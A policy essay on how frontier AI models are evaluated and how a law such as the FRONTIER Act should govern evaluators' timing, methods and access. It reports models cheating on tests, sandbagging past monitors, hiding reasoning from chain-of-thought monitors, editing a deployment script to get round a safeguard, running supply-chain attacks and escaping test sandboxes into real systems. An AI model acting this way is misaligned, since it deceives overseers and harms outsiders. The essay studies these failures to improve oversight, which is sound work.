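| Frontier developer | Has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | A public report with each new or substantially modified model; incident reports |
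| Large frontier developer | Also has revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending | Registration, a published framework, a yearly compliance audit, and regular summaries of risks from internal use |
| Very large frontier developer | Also has revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI development spending | Ongoing adequacy assessment by a licensed IVO |

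The spending and revenue tests cover the previous 36 months and include affiliated companies. The spending test is useful because it can identify an ambitious company before it has many customers. But the rules apply only to companies that meet both tests, so a research laboratory that spent $3 billion in three years and earned $10 million would not have to register, publish a framework or hire an auditor. If it used its model only internally, it would not have to publish a model report either. Dropping the revenue test for companies that meet the spending test would cover such laboratories without affecting small businesses.

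Money and computation are only indirect measures of danger. The Carnegie Endowment noted in October 2025 that SB 53's threshold would not capture DeepSeek's latest models, although CAISI had found them far more vulnerable to hijacking and jailbreaking (attempts to get round a model's safeguards) than similar American ones. A threshold based on measured capability would fit the purpose better, but a government would have to test a model before it could decide whether to require an evaluation. The EU AI Act partly solves this by also letting the Commission designate models below the computation threshold on the basis of their capabilities. A short screening test for models just under the threshold would give officials evidence for such decisions.

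### When should the tests take place?

The earliest useful time to evaluate a model is before the company's own staff begin to rely on it. Testing then could catch a model that would escape control inside the company or be especially dangerous if stolen. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on California's law, notes that models have already exploited unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to outside databases.

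In other industries, companies register products before the public can buy them. American drug makers do so before clinical trials, and pesticide makers before manufacture. The 2024 design, however, would not require registration until release. Testing a model before internal use would delay research as well as sales, and it could not cover safeguards that the developer had yet to build. Such testing is easiest to justify for above-threshold models that the company plans to connect to its own code and networks. The FRONTIER Act would make large developers send the government a summary of internal risks, normally every three months, so a dangerous model could be in use for weeks before officials heard of it.

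Pre-release testing examines a model just before its largest increase in exposure, when strangers start looking for ways to misuse it. It can't prevent earlier accidents inside the company or account for anything that changes afterwards. Because testing delays the launch, the developer also has a strong reason to hurry the evaluator. The FRONTIER Act avoids the delay by requiring only the developer's own report at launch. IVO reports can be up to six months apart, so a very large developer could sell a new model for nearly that long before an outsider's regular report covered it. Whether the law should make a company wait for the result is a separate question about the regulator's powers.

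Testing a model again after each substantial modification would keep results current if the developer classified its changes honestly. But if a full evaluation took six weeks and a developer updated its model every four, the evaluator would never catch up. Shorter tests focused on what had changed would help. The law should also let developers install urgent safety fixes immediately and test them afterwards, since having to wait would leave people using the more dangerous version.

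A model could be evaluated after an incident, which can reveal a problem that nobody thought to test for. This wouldn't delay a launch, but some harm may already have happened, and someone has to notice the incident. A model that hides its misbehaviour might therefore never trigger an evaluation. The FRONTIER Act would let the Under Secretary order an extra assessment after a critical safety incident or a substantial modification, but only for the largest developers.

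Tests at fixed intervals catch gradual changes. Even if a model's weights stay the same for a year, it may become more dangerous as people find better prompts or build better tools for it. Regular tests need not delay anything, but a problem that appears just after one test can go unnoticed until the next. For that reason, the FRONTIER Act would also require an IVO to send a supplementary report within seven days of concluding that an earlier favourable finding no longer held.

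McKernon and colleagues chose twice-yearly updates to registry entries because they thought quarterly updates would burden companies and yearly updates would leave entries out of date. Six months is also a reasonable starting point for how long evaluation results stay valid, but they should expire sooner if the model, its tools or its safeguards change substantially. Alignment results should expire after any further training that could alter the model's tendencies, even if its abilities stay the same.

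## What can an evaluator establish about safety and alignment?

An evaluator can prove that a model is able to do something by getting it to do it. Proving that a model can't do something, or never would, is much harder, because the next attempt might turn out differently. How much a law can require of outside evaluators depends largely on this difference.

### Dangerous capabilities

In a capability test, the evaluator gives the model tools, time and a task that stands in for a harmful one, then records whether the model succeeds. Evaluators usually switch off the safeguards first to learn what the model could do for someone who got past them.

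Zero Energy, a simulated company network, is the hardest hacking test built by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI gave each model a computer connected to the network but no login details, and told it to take control of the Windows systems in the research division. Unlike AISI's earlier tests, this one had no deliberately planted route in. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and the earlier GPT-6 Astra in all 11 of its completed runs. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

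These results are strong evidence of ability, but only on one network. A model with a true success rate below 78% would succeed twelve times out of twelve less than 5% of the time. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) explains that the network was small, had no security staff watching it, and ran without a Windows feature that protects stored login details. A configuration error also let the models reach internal systems they should have had to break into first. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned against treating the test as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation, but still told organisations to revisit their risk assessments.

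A failed test supports a much weaker conclusion. GPT-5.6 Sol's failures show that it could not break in with those tools, that budget and no human help, and AISI notes that changing any of these could improve a model's results. Expert forecasts are also a poor guide to how long models will keep failing a test. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had predicted no model released in 2026 would solve Zero Energy.

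Results also depend on how hard the testers try. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report that OpenAI published with the model in September, describes tests by Irregular, an outside security company. GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges in attacking real software and hardware, compared with 34 for its predecessor, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI's own experts let the model work with up to 64 helper agents, and it built a working attack on a hardened operating system within 12 hours. The targets were probably different, so the results don't contradict each other. But a regulator with only Irregular's report might have put the model in a lower risk category than OpenAI did.

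The scoring method can also determine whether a model crosses a threshold. OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra 60 multiple-choice questions about practical obstacles to making a biological weapon, with a warning level of 80%, based on experts' answers. The model scored 63%, but it refused many of the questions, and its score is 90% if every refusal counts as a correct answer. OpenAI relies on the higher figure, which is sensible because someone who gets past the refusals gets whatever knowledge the model was withholding. SecureBio, a non-profit that also tested the model, leaves refused questions out of its scores, which would give a result of about 86%. Testers can avoid most of this problem if the developer supplies a version of the model trained not to refuse.

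A high score can also overstate ability. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a set of 41 known flaws in a browser component, but OpenAI suspects some of them were in its training data. In one task, the model failed to exploit the target flaw, recalled a different published flaw and used that instead. OpenAI then built a second set from flaws disclosed after the model's training data ended, and the model still did much better than its predecessor.

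Mistakes in a test can also reveal answers. OpenAI dropped a protein test partly because early versions of the model had used a label containing "single_true" to infer how many answers were correct.

### When a model cheats

A model may also reach a test's goal by breaking the rules. The testing organisation METR encountered this in June 2026 when it tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon. A time horizon is the length of task that a model completes 50% of the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In one task the model used its trial submissions to extract information about hidden tests, and in another it retrieved source code that contained the expected answer. METR (2026) got very different estimates depending on how it scored such attempts.

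| How METR treats cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (its usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discards the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range that METR's tasks can measure reliably |

METR does not consider any of these a robust measurement. Counting cheating as failure may understate a model's ability, since the model might have been able to solve the task honestly. Discarding the attempts that involved cheating leaves no data for several of the longest tasks, which helps explain the very wide interval. METR instead relied on other test scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend to conclude that the model could not fully automate AI research. If a law had set a limit of 24 hours, whether the model passed would have depended on the scoring rule.

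AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* found that every model it examined sometimes tried to cheat on cybersecurity tests without being prompted. According to The Decoder, the rates ranged from 7.8% of runs for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. More capable models did not cheat more often, so AISI suspects that training methods matter a great deal.

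AISI checks transcripts by hand to keep cheating out of its published scores, and as far as it knows, those scores include no successful cheating. This is slow, and developers who want to launch a model will press evaluators to hurry. Asking models whether they cheated can't replace the checks, because their answers did not consistently disclose cheating and described it as wrong less than half the time.

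### Safeguards

In a safeguard test, the evaluator leaves the model's protections on and tries to get around them. These include training to refuse harmful requests and separate filters that screen conversations. The most serious finding is a universal jailbreak, a method that works on many forbidden requests.

One successful jailbreak proves that a safeguard can fail, and the developer can usually reproduce it. If testers find none, that shows only that people with their skills, access and time did not succeed. A record of the testers' effort is therefore more useful than a pass or fail. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* says that the time AISI's testers needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, roughly a 40-fold increase. Every system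 they tested was still vulnerable to some kind of bypass.

A measurement of the effort needed to defeat a safeguard can go out of date even if the model doesn't change. In February 2026, two months after that announcement, AISI published an automated technique for generating universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. A safeguard that takes a skilled person eight hours to defeat offers less protection once a program can defeat it.

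Four private firms tested GPT-6 Astra's safeguards before release, and none found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for severity. OpenAI's own automated searches did find some that got the model to help write cyberattacks, and the company took steps to block them. Those searches had access to the model's private reasoning and the policies behind its filters, and part of the work used about 200,000 hours of AI chip time. The outside firms reported their results honestly, but their failure to find such a jailbreak did not show that none existed.

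A low failure rate also protects less than it appears to, because attackers can keep trying. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success and the attempts are independent, someone who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of getting through at least once (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63). Gray Swan, a security testing company, therefore reports success over several attempts. It hid malicious instructions in material that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol read while working. With 15 attempts per scenario, the estimated success rate was 8.5% against Astra and 27% against Sol.

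A test of whether a model refuses harmful requests should also include harmless ones. SecureBio found that GPT-6 Astra refused 82.9% of the biology requests that it should refuse, up from 66.2% for its predecessor, but allowed 95.3% of the harmless ones, down from 99%. If a law set only a minimum refusal rate, the easiest way to comply would be to refuse more requests from legitimate biologists.

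### How a model behaves when it could break the rules

According to AISI, working out whether a model will misbehave is "a significantly harder scientific problem" than measuring what it can do. Evaluators usually build a situation in which breaking the rules would help the model finish its task, then count how often the model breaks them.

AISI did this with GPT-6 Astra before the model's release, using a scenario based on recent cases in which models had attacked real open-source software projects. The model had to solve a difficult hacking exercise after earlier attempts had failed, and someone seemed to have left the internet connection on by accident. The internet was simulated, with other AI models writing its responses.

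In some runs, GPT-6 Astra invented false identities, used them to win software developers' trust, and tried to insert malicious code into projects unrelated to the exercise. This is a supply-chain attack, which can reach everyone who installs the affected software. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of its runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%, and GPT-5.5 in none.

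OpenAI's system card, published earlier that month, gives a lower figure of 60 runs out of 499, or 12%. Differences in the set-up or in what counted as an attack might explain the gap. The 12% applies to instructions that did not say whether the internet was off limits. When AISI ruled out the internet more explicitly, the figure fell to 2 runs out of 500. This change in the instructions reduced the rate about thirtyfold, so a single rate for "attacks on outsiders" in a registry entry would mean very little.

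GPT-6 Astra, the newer model, behaved much worse than GPT-5.6 Sol in AISI's test, but OpenAI's own tests ranked them the other way. In one of these tests, OpenAI gave both models extremely hard hacking problems and planted an easier, forbidden target nearby. Sol mounted a substantial attack on the forbidden target in 55.4% of runs, and Astra never did.

Both results could be right, because the situations differ. AISI's comparison may also partly reflect ability, since a more skilled model will complete more of the attacks it starts. OpenAI built its test after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July. It says it did not train the model on similar scenarios, although it did penalise cheating in other training tasks. The disagreement is good evidence for outside testing, because an official who saw only the developer's results would have thought the newer model safer in every relevant way.

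Competing developers can also evaluate each other's models. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own alignment tests on each other's public models, with some safeguards relaxed. Anthropic found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help with simulated misuse than its own Claude models or OpenAI's o3, and that o3 behaved at least as well as Claude on most measures. OpenAI found that Claude models refused up to 70% of the questions in a test for invented facts, so they made fewer false statements but also answered fewer questions. The exercise showed that outsiders can quickly find faults in a competitor's model, but because each company chose its own tests, the results can't establish which company's models were better aligned overall. The models tested are also now well out of date.

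A more realistic method is to replay real work. OpenAI replayed 54,218 past tasks that its employees had given to coding models, with GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol each producing the next step. An automated monitor flagged serious misconduct, such as disabling monitoring or deleting data without permission, in 34 cases for GPT-6 Astra and 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. In one flagged case, a user asked GPT-6 Astra to make emergency changes and deploy them without review. A safeguard blocked the deployment, so the model altered the deployment script to allow an exception.

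This method covers ordinary situations that a test designer might not think of. But it depends on the monitor's judgement, and OpenAI employees use models differently from the public. An outside evaluator would also need the developer's private records to repeat it.

### Hidden objectives, reasoning and internals

Behavioural tests check for particular kinds of misconduct. In an alignment audit, investigators try to discover whether a model has an unintended objective, without knowing in advance what it might be. The accuracy of an audit is hard to check because nobody knows whether an ordinary model has such an objective.

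In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Anthropic researchers deliberately gave a model a hidden objective. They first gave it documents about supposed quirks in the system that scores answers during training, such as a preference for chocolate in recipes. They then trained it to exploit some of these quirks. The model also exploited quirks it had seen only in the documents, which suggests it had learned a general aim of getting high scores from that system.

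Four teams investigated the model without knowing any of this, and three found the objective. Those three could examine the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only send the model questions and read its replies.

The experiment shows that an audit can work. Investigators who find an objective can test their explanation by predicting how the model will behave in new situations. But the experiment involved only one model and one planted objective, which had left clear traces in the training documents. An objective that arises by accident might be harder to find. The fourth team failed with only the access an ordinary customer has, so regulators may not be able to rely on audits by evaluators with no more access than that.

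Some of the teams used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks down a model's internal activity into many features, some of which correspond to recognisable ideas. Such a feature can give investigators a lead, but they must still show that it affects what the model does. Failing to find a suspicious feature proves little, since the tool may have missed it. OpenAI uses simpler detectors of internal activity to catch harmful answers as a model writes them. It has to train these separately for each model because the patterns differ, so evaluators could not validate one detector and use it on every model in a registry.

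Evaluators can also read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works. If a model writes that it will break a rule and then breaks it, that is good evidence the violation was deliberate. Reasoning that shows no sign of wrongdoing is weaker evidence that the model behaved well, because AISI found that models often cheated without mentioning it in their chain of thought.

Chains of thought may be getting less reliable. OpenAI asked models to follow odd rules in their reasoning, such as avoiding certain words. In passages of around 1,000 tokens, GPT-6 Astra followed the rules 60.9% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1% and GPT-5.5 1.7%. AISI also found that, without writing any reasoning, GPT-6 Astra could solve half of a set of maths problems that take people about 31 minutes. GPT-5.6 Sol could solve half only when the problems took people under 4 minutes.

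Monitors catch more misconduct when they can see a model's actions as well as its reasoning. In one experiment, OpenAI instructed GPT-6 Astra to attack a forbidden target and told it that a monitor was reading only its reasoning. The model wrote much less, and the monitor missed more of its attacks. A monitor that could see the full record caught every attack. But those attacks were blatant, and a full record helps less when misconduct looks like an honest mistake.

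### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that someone is testing it. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use, or worse if it decides that nothing in the test is real and so no one can get hurt. AISI's supply-chain results may overstate how badly GPT-6 Astra would behave in real use, because the model often considered whether its surroundings were simulated and sometimes spotted real errors in the simulation.

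In the latest tests, models often mentioned being evaluated. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that GPT-6 Astra did so in 41.1% of samples at a high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the maximum, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5 at the same high setting. The rate was only 9.6% in OpenAI's replay of employees' work, so realistic tests reduce the problem without removing it. These figures count only written mentions, and a model might recognise a test without mentioning it.

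Evaluation awareness also makes good results hard to interpret. In Apollo's simulated research task, GPT-6 Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Apollo, which had only three days for testing, concluded that with so much evaluation awareness, low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment either way.

A model could also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. A developer might then release a dangerous model because its scores made it look harmless. To test whether GPT-6 Astra could do this, OpenAI told it to underperform. Its accuracy on questions about hazardous knowledge fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told it to hide this, a monitor that read its reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the deliberate errors, compared with nearly 100% for GPT-5.6 Sol. On a programming test, the monitor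 caught none of GPT-6 Astra's deliberate errors.

These experiments show that the model can sandbag when instructed, but they are not evidence that it does so on its own. Still, OpenAI concedes that it probably could not reliably detect sandbagging if the model tried it. A low capability score therefore needs support from other evidence, such as earlier models' scores on similar tasks.

Evaluation awareness undermines a certificate of alignment even more. Such a certificate would rest on the inference that a model that behaves well in tests will also behave well in use, which is unreliable if the model can tell the two apart. METR found GPT-5.6 Sol's obvious misconduct somewhat reassuring, because a developer that notices this much would probably notice worse. If later models showed far fewer faults, METR might become more worried, since those models might have learned to avoid detection.

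### How many clean runs are enough?

Suppose an evaluator runs Pellow's model 300 times and it never misbehaves. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when p is about 1%. The evaluator can therefore claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. Dividing 3 by the number of clean runs gives a good approximation of this upper limit. Supporting a failure rate below 1 in 10,000 at the same confidence takes about 30,000 clean runs.

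Whether a 1% failure rate is low enough depends on how much the model is used. If customers gave it a million similar tasks a day, that rate would mean 10,000 failures daily, and a rate of 1 in 10,000 would still mean 100.

Large samples are realistic only when runs are short. Apollo did 20,000 runs in one part of its test, but the median successful run of GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security. At that price, 30,000 runs would cost about $5 million.

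The calculation also assumes that the runs are independent. An evaluator who repeats three scenarios 100 times each learns a lot about how the model behaves in those scenarios but very little about its behavior in others.

Even a very large sample can mislead if the tests differ from real use. In Apollo's 20,000 runs, the prompt explained what harm false data would do, and GPT-6 Astra never falsified any. By the rule of three, this supports a failure rate below 0.015%. Without the explanation, the model falsified data in 0.17% of runs, more than eleven times that limit. The limit was valid only for prompts that included the explanation.

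Evaluation awareness weakens the result in the same way. If Pellow's model recognises half of its tests and always behaves well in those, 300 clean runs provide only as much evidence as about 150, and the upper limit on how often it misbehaves in real use rises to 2%. If it recognises all of them, the runs set no upper limit.

### Which findings could carry legal weight?

A law can reasonably require developers to have all these tests done and evaluators to report the test conditions. The legal consequences of each result should depend on what conclusions that result can support.

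| Finding | Reasonable legal use | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The model completed a dangerous task | Trigger for stronger safeguards or closer review | The test may be easier than the real world |
| The model failed a dangerous task | Evidence for a limited time, for that version and those tools | More effort might succeed, or the model may have sandbagged |
| Testers got past a safeguard | Duty to fix it and test again | Some bypasses yield little useful help |
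| Testers found no way past | Evidence, recorded with the hours and access they had | Someone else may find one |
| The model seriously broke the rules in a test | Duty to investigate and explain | The model may have known that it was a simulation |
| The model behaved well, or an audit found no hidden objective | Evidence without a pass mark | The model may behave differently in real use |

A pass mark is easiest to defend for known jailbreaks. An evaluator could keep a private collection of attacks that have worked before and require each new version of a model to block them. OpenAI already runs similar tests on its own models. Passing would show only that the developer had fixed old faults, but this is worth knowing, and another evaluator could check the result.

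A pass mark for alignment might make things worse. If developers could sell a model only when it misbehaved in fewer than 1% of test runs, they would have a strong incentive to keep training it until it passed. That training might improve the model's behaviour or its ability to recognise the test, and the score would be the same in either case.

In Pellow's case, the network break-ins are reliable enough evidence to trigger a legal duty, because a second evaluator could reproduce them. The edited grading files would justify an order to find out why the model changed them. If Pellow then retrained the model and it left the files alone in 300 new runs, the registry should record the number of runs and how the evaluator conducted them, but should not describe the model as aligned.

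## What access would evaluators need?

An evaluator with black-box access can only send the model questions and read its answers, as an ordinary customer does. That is enough to show that a model does something dangerous, but seldom enough to find out why or whether the developer already knew. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue that access to the model's inner workings allows stronger attacks and lets the evaluator study or retrain the model. Access to the developer's code, data and internal findings lets the evaluator examine how the company built the model and choose better tests. Casper, Ezell and colleagues also want auditors to disclose what access they had, because readers can't interpret the results without knowing it.

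| Access | What it can help establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary queries | Whether a customer can get dangerous help or get past the safeguards | What the model could do with its safeguards off |
| A version without safeguards | What the model could do for someone who defeated them | How well the product on sale resists attack |
| Visible reasoning | Whether the model seems to have broken a rule knowingly or noticed the test | Anything the model doesn't write down |
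| Weights and internal activity | Whether extra training brings out hidden abilities; clues to unintended aims | How the company uses and monitors the model |
| Training records and earlier versions | When a behaviour appeared, and whether training rewarded it | Whether anyone at the company noticed |
| Staff and internal messages | What the company knew, and problems the evaluator hadn't thought of | Anything staff don't know or are afraid to say |

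Pellow's model edits the files used to grade its work. An evaluator could discover this with ordinary queries, and the model's reasoning might show that it had identified the files as off limits. But only the training records could show that Pellow had accidentally rewarded earlier versions for doing the same thing. A regulator could use that finding to judge whether Pellow's proposed fix dealt with the cause.

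Evidence since 2024 mostly supports Casper and colleagues. In Anthropic's hidden-objective experiment, only the team limited to queries failed to find the objective, though one team is too few to show how much the extra access helped. OpenAI also had deeper access than the four outside firms when it searched for jailbreaks in GPT-6 Astra, and it found more, but the computing time it used may explain part of the difference.

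The timing of access also matters. OpenAI has given outsiders early versions of its models since GPT-4, but Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outside tests have often come too late because they were run on the final version shortly before release. Such tests could not have caught the July break-in at Hugging Face, which arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, for example whether its monitors cover every internal use of a model.

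Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) lists four claims that a developer should be able to make about a model:

- training did not reward it for subverting its developer
- strong tests find no tendency to do so
- it has never tried to do so during internal use
- the developer would detect any reasoning about doing so

An evaluator with only the finished model could check the second claim, but checking the others requires access to training records, logs of internal use, and the developer's monitoring systems. Apollo has a commercial interest in this argument because it wants to do such evaluations, but the list is a good guide to what a law on alignment evaluations should let evaluators see.

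Companies have already shared some of this material voluntarily. METR (2025), a review of Anthropic's risk report, drew on internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees. For a 2026 review, Anthropic gave METR a draft internal review, answers to more than two dozen questions, and a version of another report that included five passages withheld from the public (METR, *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, 2026). METR tried to mark the conclusions that relied on private evidence, so readers could tell which ones they had to take on trust.

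### Why developers restrict access

Developers have good reasons to limit what outsiders see. An evaluator who works for several companies could pass one company's training methods to another, even by accident. Anyone who copies a model's weights can keep the model and remove its safeguards. A detailed report on how a filter works could help people defeat it, and the Frontier Model Forum raises this concern about documents on safeguards. The Forum adds that an outsider may be unable to repeat a test exactly if doing so would expose trade secrets or require systems the company can't share securely.

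Attackers also target evaluators. METR reported two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and in the other, attackers probed METR's public systems. METR believes no sensitive information was reached, but an evaluator holding unreleased weights from several developers would be a much more attractive target.

Weights are safest if they stay on the developer's servers. With secure remote access, the evaluator sends instructions to those servers and receives the results. The evaluator can then retrain a copy of the model or study its internal activity without being able to download it. However, the evaluator has to trust that the model on the server is the one on sale. They could partly check this by comparing the server model's answers with the public version's.

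On-site review suits training records and internal documents because evaluators can read them on the developer's machines without taking copies. But the developer may see which files they open and guess what they are investigating. Evaluators could also leak what they remember, a risk that vetting can reduce. A public authority should do the vetting, because a developer could use it to exclude its harshest critics.

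Limits on copying are harder to reconcile with a good audit. If an evaluator leaves with no notes and the developer later disputes a finding, nobody can check who is right. A reasonable compromise would be to keep the evaluator's notes and copies at the developer's office, on a locked machine that a regulator could open but the developer could not.

### What the FRONTIER Act would guarantee

Under the bill before the U.S. House of Representatives, the compliance auditor would get timely access to all "materials, records, personnel, systems" and other information reasonably necessary for the audit. The IVO, which judges adequacy at the very largest developers, would get almost the same access. A developer that refused access to either could face a penalty of up to $1 million a day.

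The clauses differ more in what they let the developer restrict.

| | Compliance auditor | IVO |
|---|---|---|
| What restrictions may protect | Trade secrets, confidential business information, cybersecurity, national security and public safety | Trade secrets and confidential business information |
| Limit on the restrictions | None stated | They must be reasonable and "narrowly tailored" |
| Restrictions named in the clause | Limits on taking notes, copying, keeping or removing material; on-site review; confidentiality | Confidentiality |
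| What the report must disclose | The audit's method and the kind of information reviewed | Any material limit on scope, access or information |

The auditor's clause would be easy to abuse. Suppose Pellow lets its auditor read 4,000 test records in a supervised room but forbids notes. Pellow has technically granted access to everything, but the auditor must compare the records with the promises in Pellow's framework largely from memory, and will probably miss a test that Pellow skipped. On-site review would weaken the audit much less if the auditor had enough time and could keep notes there.

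IVOs have better protection. They must keep the materials supporting each report for at least five years and show them to officials on request, which would be hard under a ban on copying. But the IVO clause protects them too much in one respect. Read literally, it would let a developer restrict how an IVO handles instructions for making a weapon only if those instructions were also confidential business information.

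Both clauses leave open who decides what is "reasonably necessary". Pellow might argue that an IVO can judge its safeguards from documents and doesn't need the weights or a version of the model without safeguards. Neither clause mentions either of these, but the bill's clause on state laws lists model weights, training data and source code among the materials that states could not newly require developers to share with evaluators.

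An IVO could refer a refusal of access to the Attorney General, but a lawsuit might outlast the six months between its reports. The bill already lets the Under Secretary review disputed redactions within 30 days. A similar but faster procedure for access disputes would help. Congress could also extend the "narrowly tailored" limit to compliance audits.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies with access like an employee's. Anthropic said these "embedded" evaluators would be able to observe training, speak to staff, and examine how it builds and deploys models, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

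Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had begun to receive such access and would publish its risk assessments. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture. Accenture already runs a joint business group with Anthropic, and an open letter by evaluators had said that embedded evaluators should not have ties of this sort.

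OpenAI named four assessors on 16 November in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Their tasks and terms vary widely:

- METR will look for misconduct in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. It can set its own priorities, but only within that run and the access OpenAI has agreed to.
- Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months, studying whether models could covertly work against the company and whether its safeguards would notice.
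- Transluce, a non-profit research lab, will spend six weeks on site reviewing OpenAI's own alignment tests, as Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* explains.
- Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, will help monitor and debug training runs. It will publish some findings, but its main audience is OpenAI's researchers.

Critics said these terms fell short of the promise. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI will choose which staff Apollo can speak to and may withhold information to protect security or intellectual property. Mother Jones' parent company has sued OpenAI, but much of the article's criticism rests on terms that OpenAI and the assessors published. Head Topics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), a repost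 of an NPR report, quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, who objects that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the work as voluntary and useful but concludes that it doesn't meet the pledge by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. That conclusion seems right. "Employee-level access" is a vague standard, since few employees can see everything. METR has suggested a better one, that outside researchers should ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions. By that standard, pre-approved contacts and a single training run are too little for a general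 judgement about alignment, though they may be enough for a narrower one.

Evaluators need time as well as permission. After the Hugging Face break-in, two METR staff and a researcher from another non-profit spent six days at OpenAI, which had first allowed them only two days. They had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, although they considered the agents much less reliable than human researchers. An access law should therefore require developers to give evaluators enough working time and computing power.

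Embedding can make evaluators better informed but less independent, because they need the company to invite them back. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator, says evaluators have told her, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in," according to Jefferson Public Radio's *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*. Evaluators who help fix a training run may also end up judging their own advice, so Goodfire would be a poor choice to certify the runs it debugs.

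Apollo's agreement with OpenAI handles some of these conflicts well. OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how a redaction affects its conclusions. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. This prevents Apollo from publishing rumours as fact, but it also lets OpenAI block testimony that only an employee could give. Apollo can at least tell readers when OpenAI has refused to confirm something.

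Employees must also feel safe talking to evaluators. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them said they believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, but OpenAI disputed this, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). One of the two, Mikita Balesni, wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. Whatever the reason for the dismissals, such fear would weaken any audit that relied on interviews. The FRONTIER Act would give evaluators access to personnel but has no clause protecting those personnel from retaliation. A law could let staff speak privately to an accredited evaluator without the company's permission, while still punishing them for leaking secrets to anyone else.

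### When a test harms someone else

Evaluations can also endanger people with no connection to the developer. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test. Anthropic disclosed that its models had escaped test environments that should have been sealed and entered outside organisations' real systems.

The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that Anthropic found four cases in which a model gained unauthorised access to the open internet. All four happened in tests built by the same outside partner, and the models ran without the safeguards that released versions have. Anthropic did not find one case from January until August.

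California has since sued OpenAI. The state's attorney general alleges that the Hugging Face break-in was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Anthropic's cases already show that outside involvement doesn't make a test safe. A law that required more hacking tests could cause more accidents unless it also gave evaluators duties to people outside the test.

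The most important of these duties is to isolate the model. The evaluator should design the test so that no single wrong setting can connect the model to the internet, and should have people outside the team try to break the isolation before the test begins. Telling the model to stay inside the test environment is not enough, since AISI found that GPT-6 Astra sometimes attacked outside targets even when told that the internet was off limits.

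Evaluators should also monitor tests as they run. An alarm that goes off whenever a test machine contacts an outside address would have a good chance of catching an escape within minutes, without anyone having to read the transcripts. Someone on duty should have the authority to stop the test without asking the developer.

If a model reaches a real system, the evaluator should tell the system's owner immediately, in enough detail for the owner to find and repair the damage. The FRONTIER Act would require the developer to report a loss of control to the Under Secretary within 72 hours, but it would not require anyone to tell the owner. The evaluator should also quickly tell other evaluators who use the same test environment, since their copies may have the same fault.

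Whoever runs the test environment should have to compensate outsiders for any harm it causes, and should carry insurance. The evaluator and developer could then divide the cost by contract, and the victim would not have to work out which of them was at fault.

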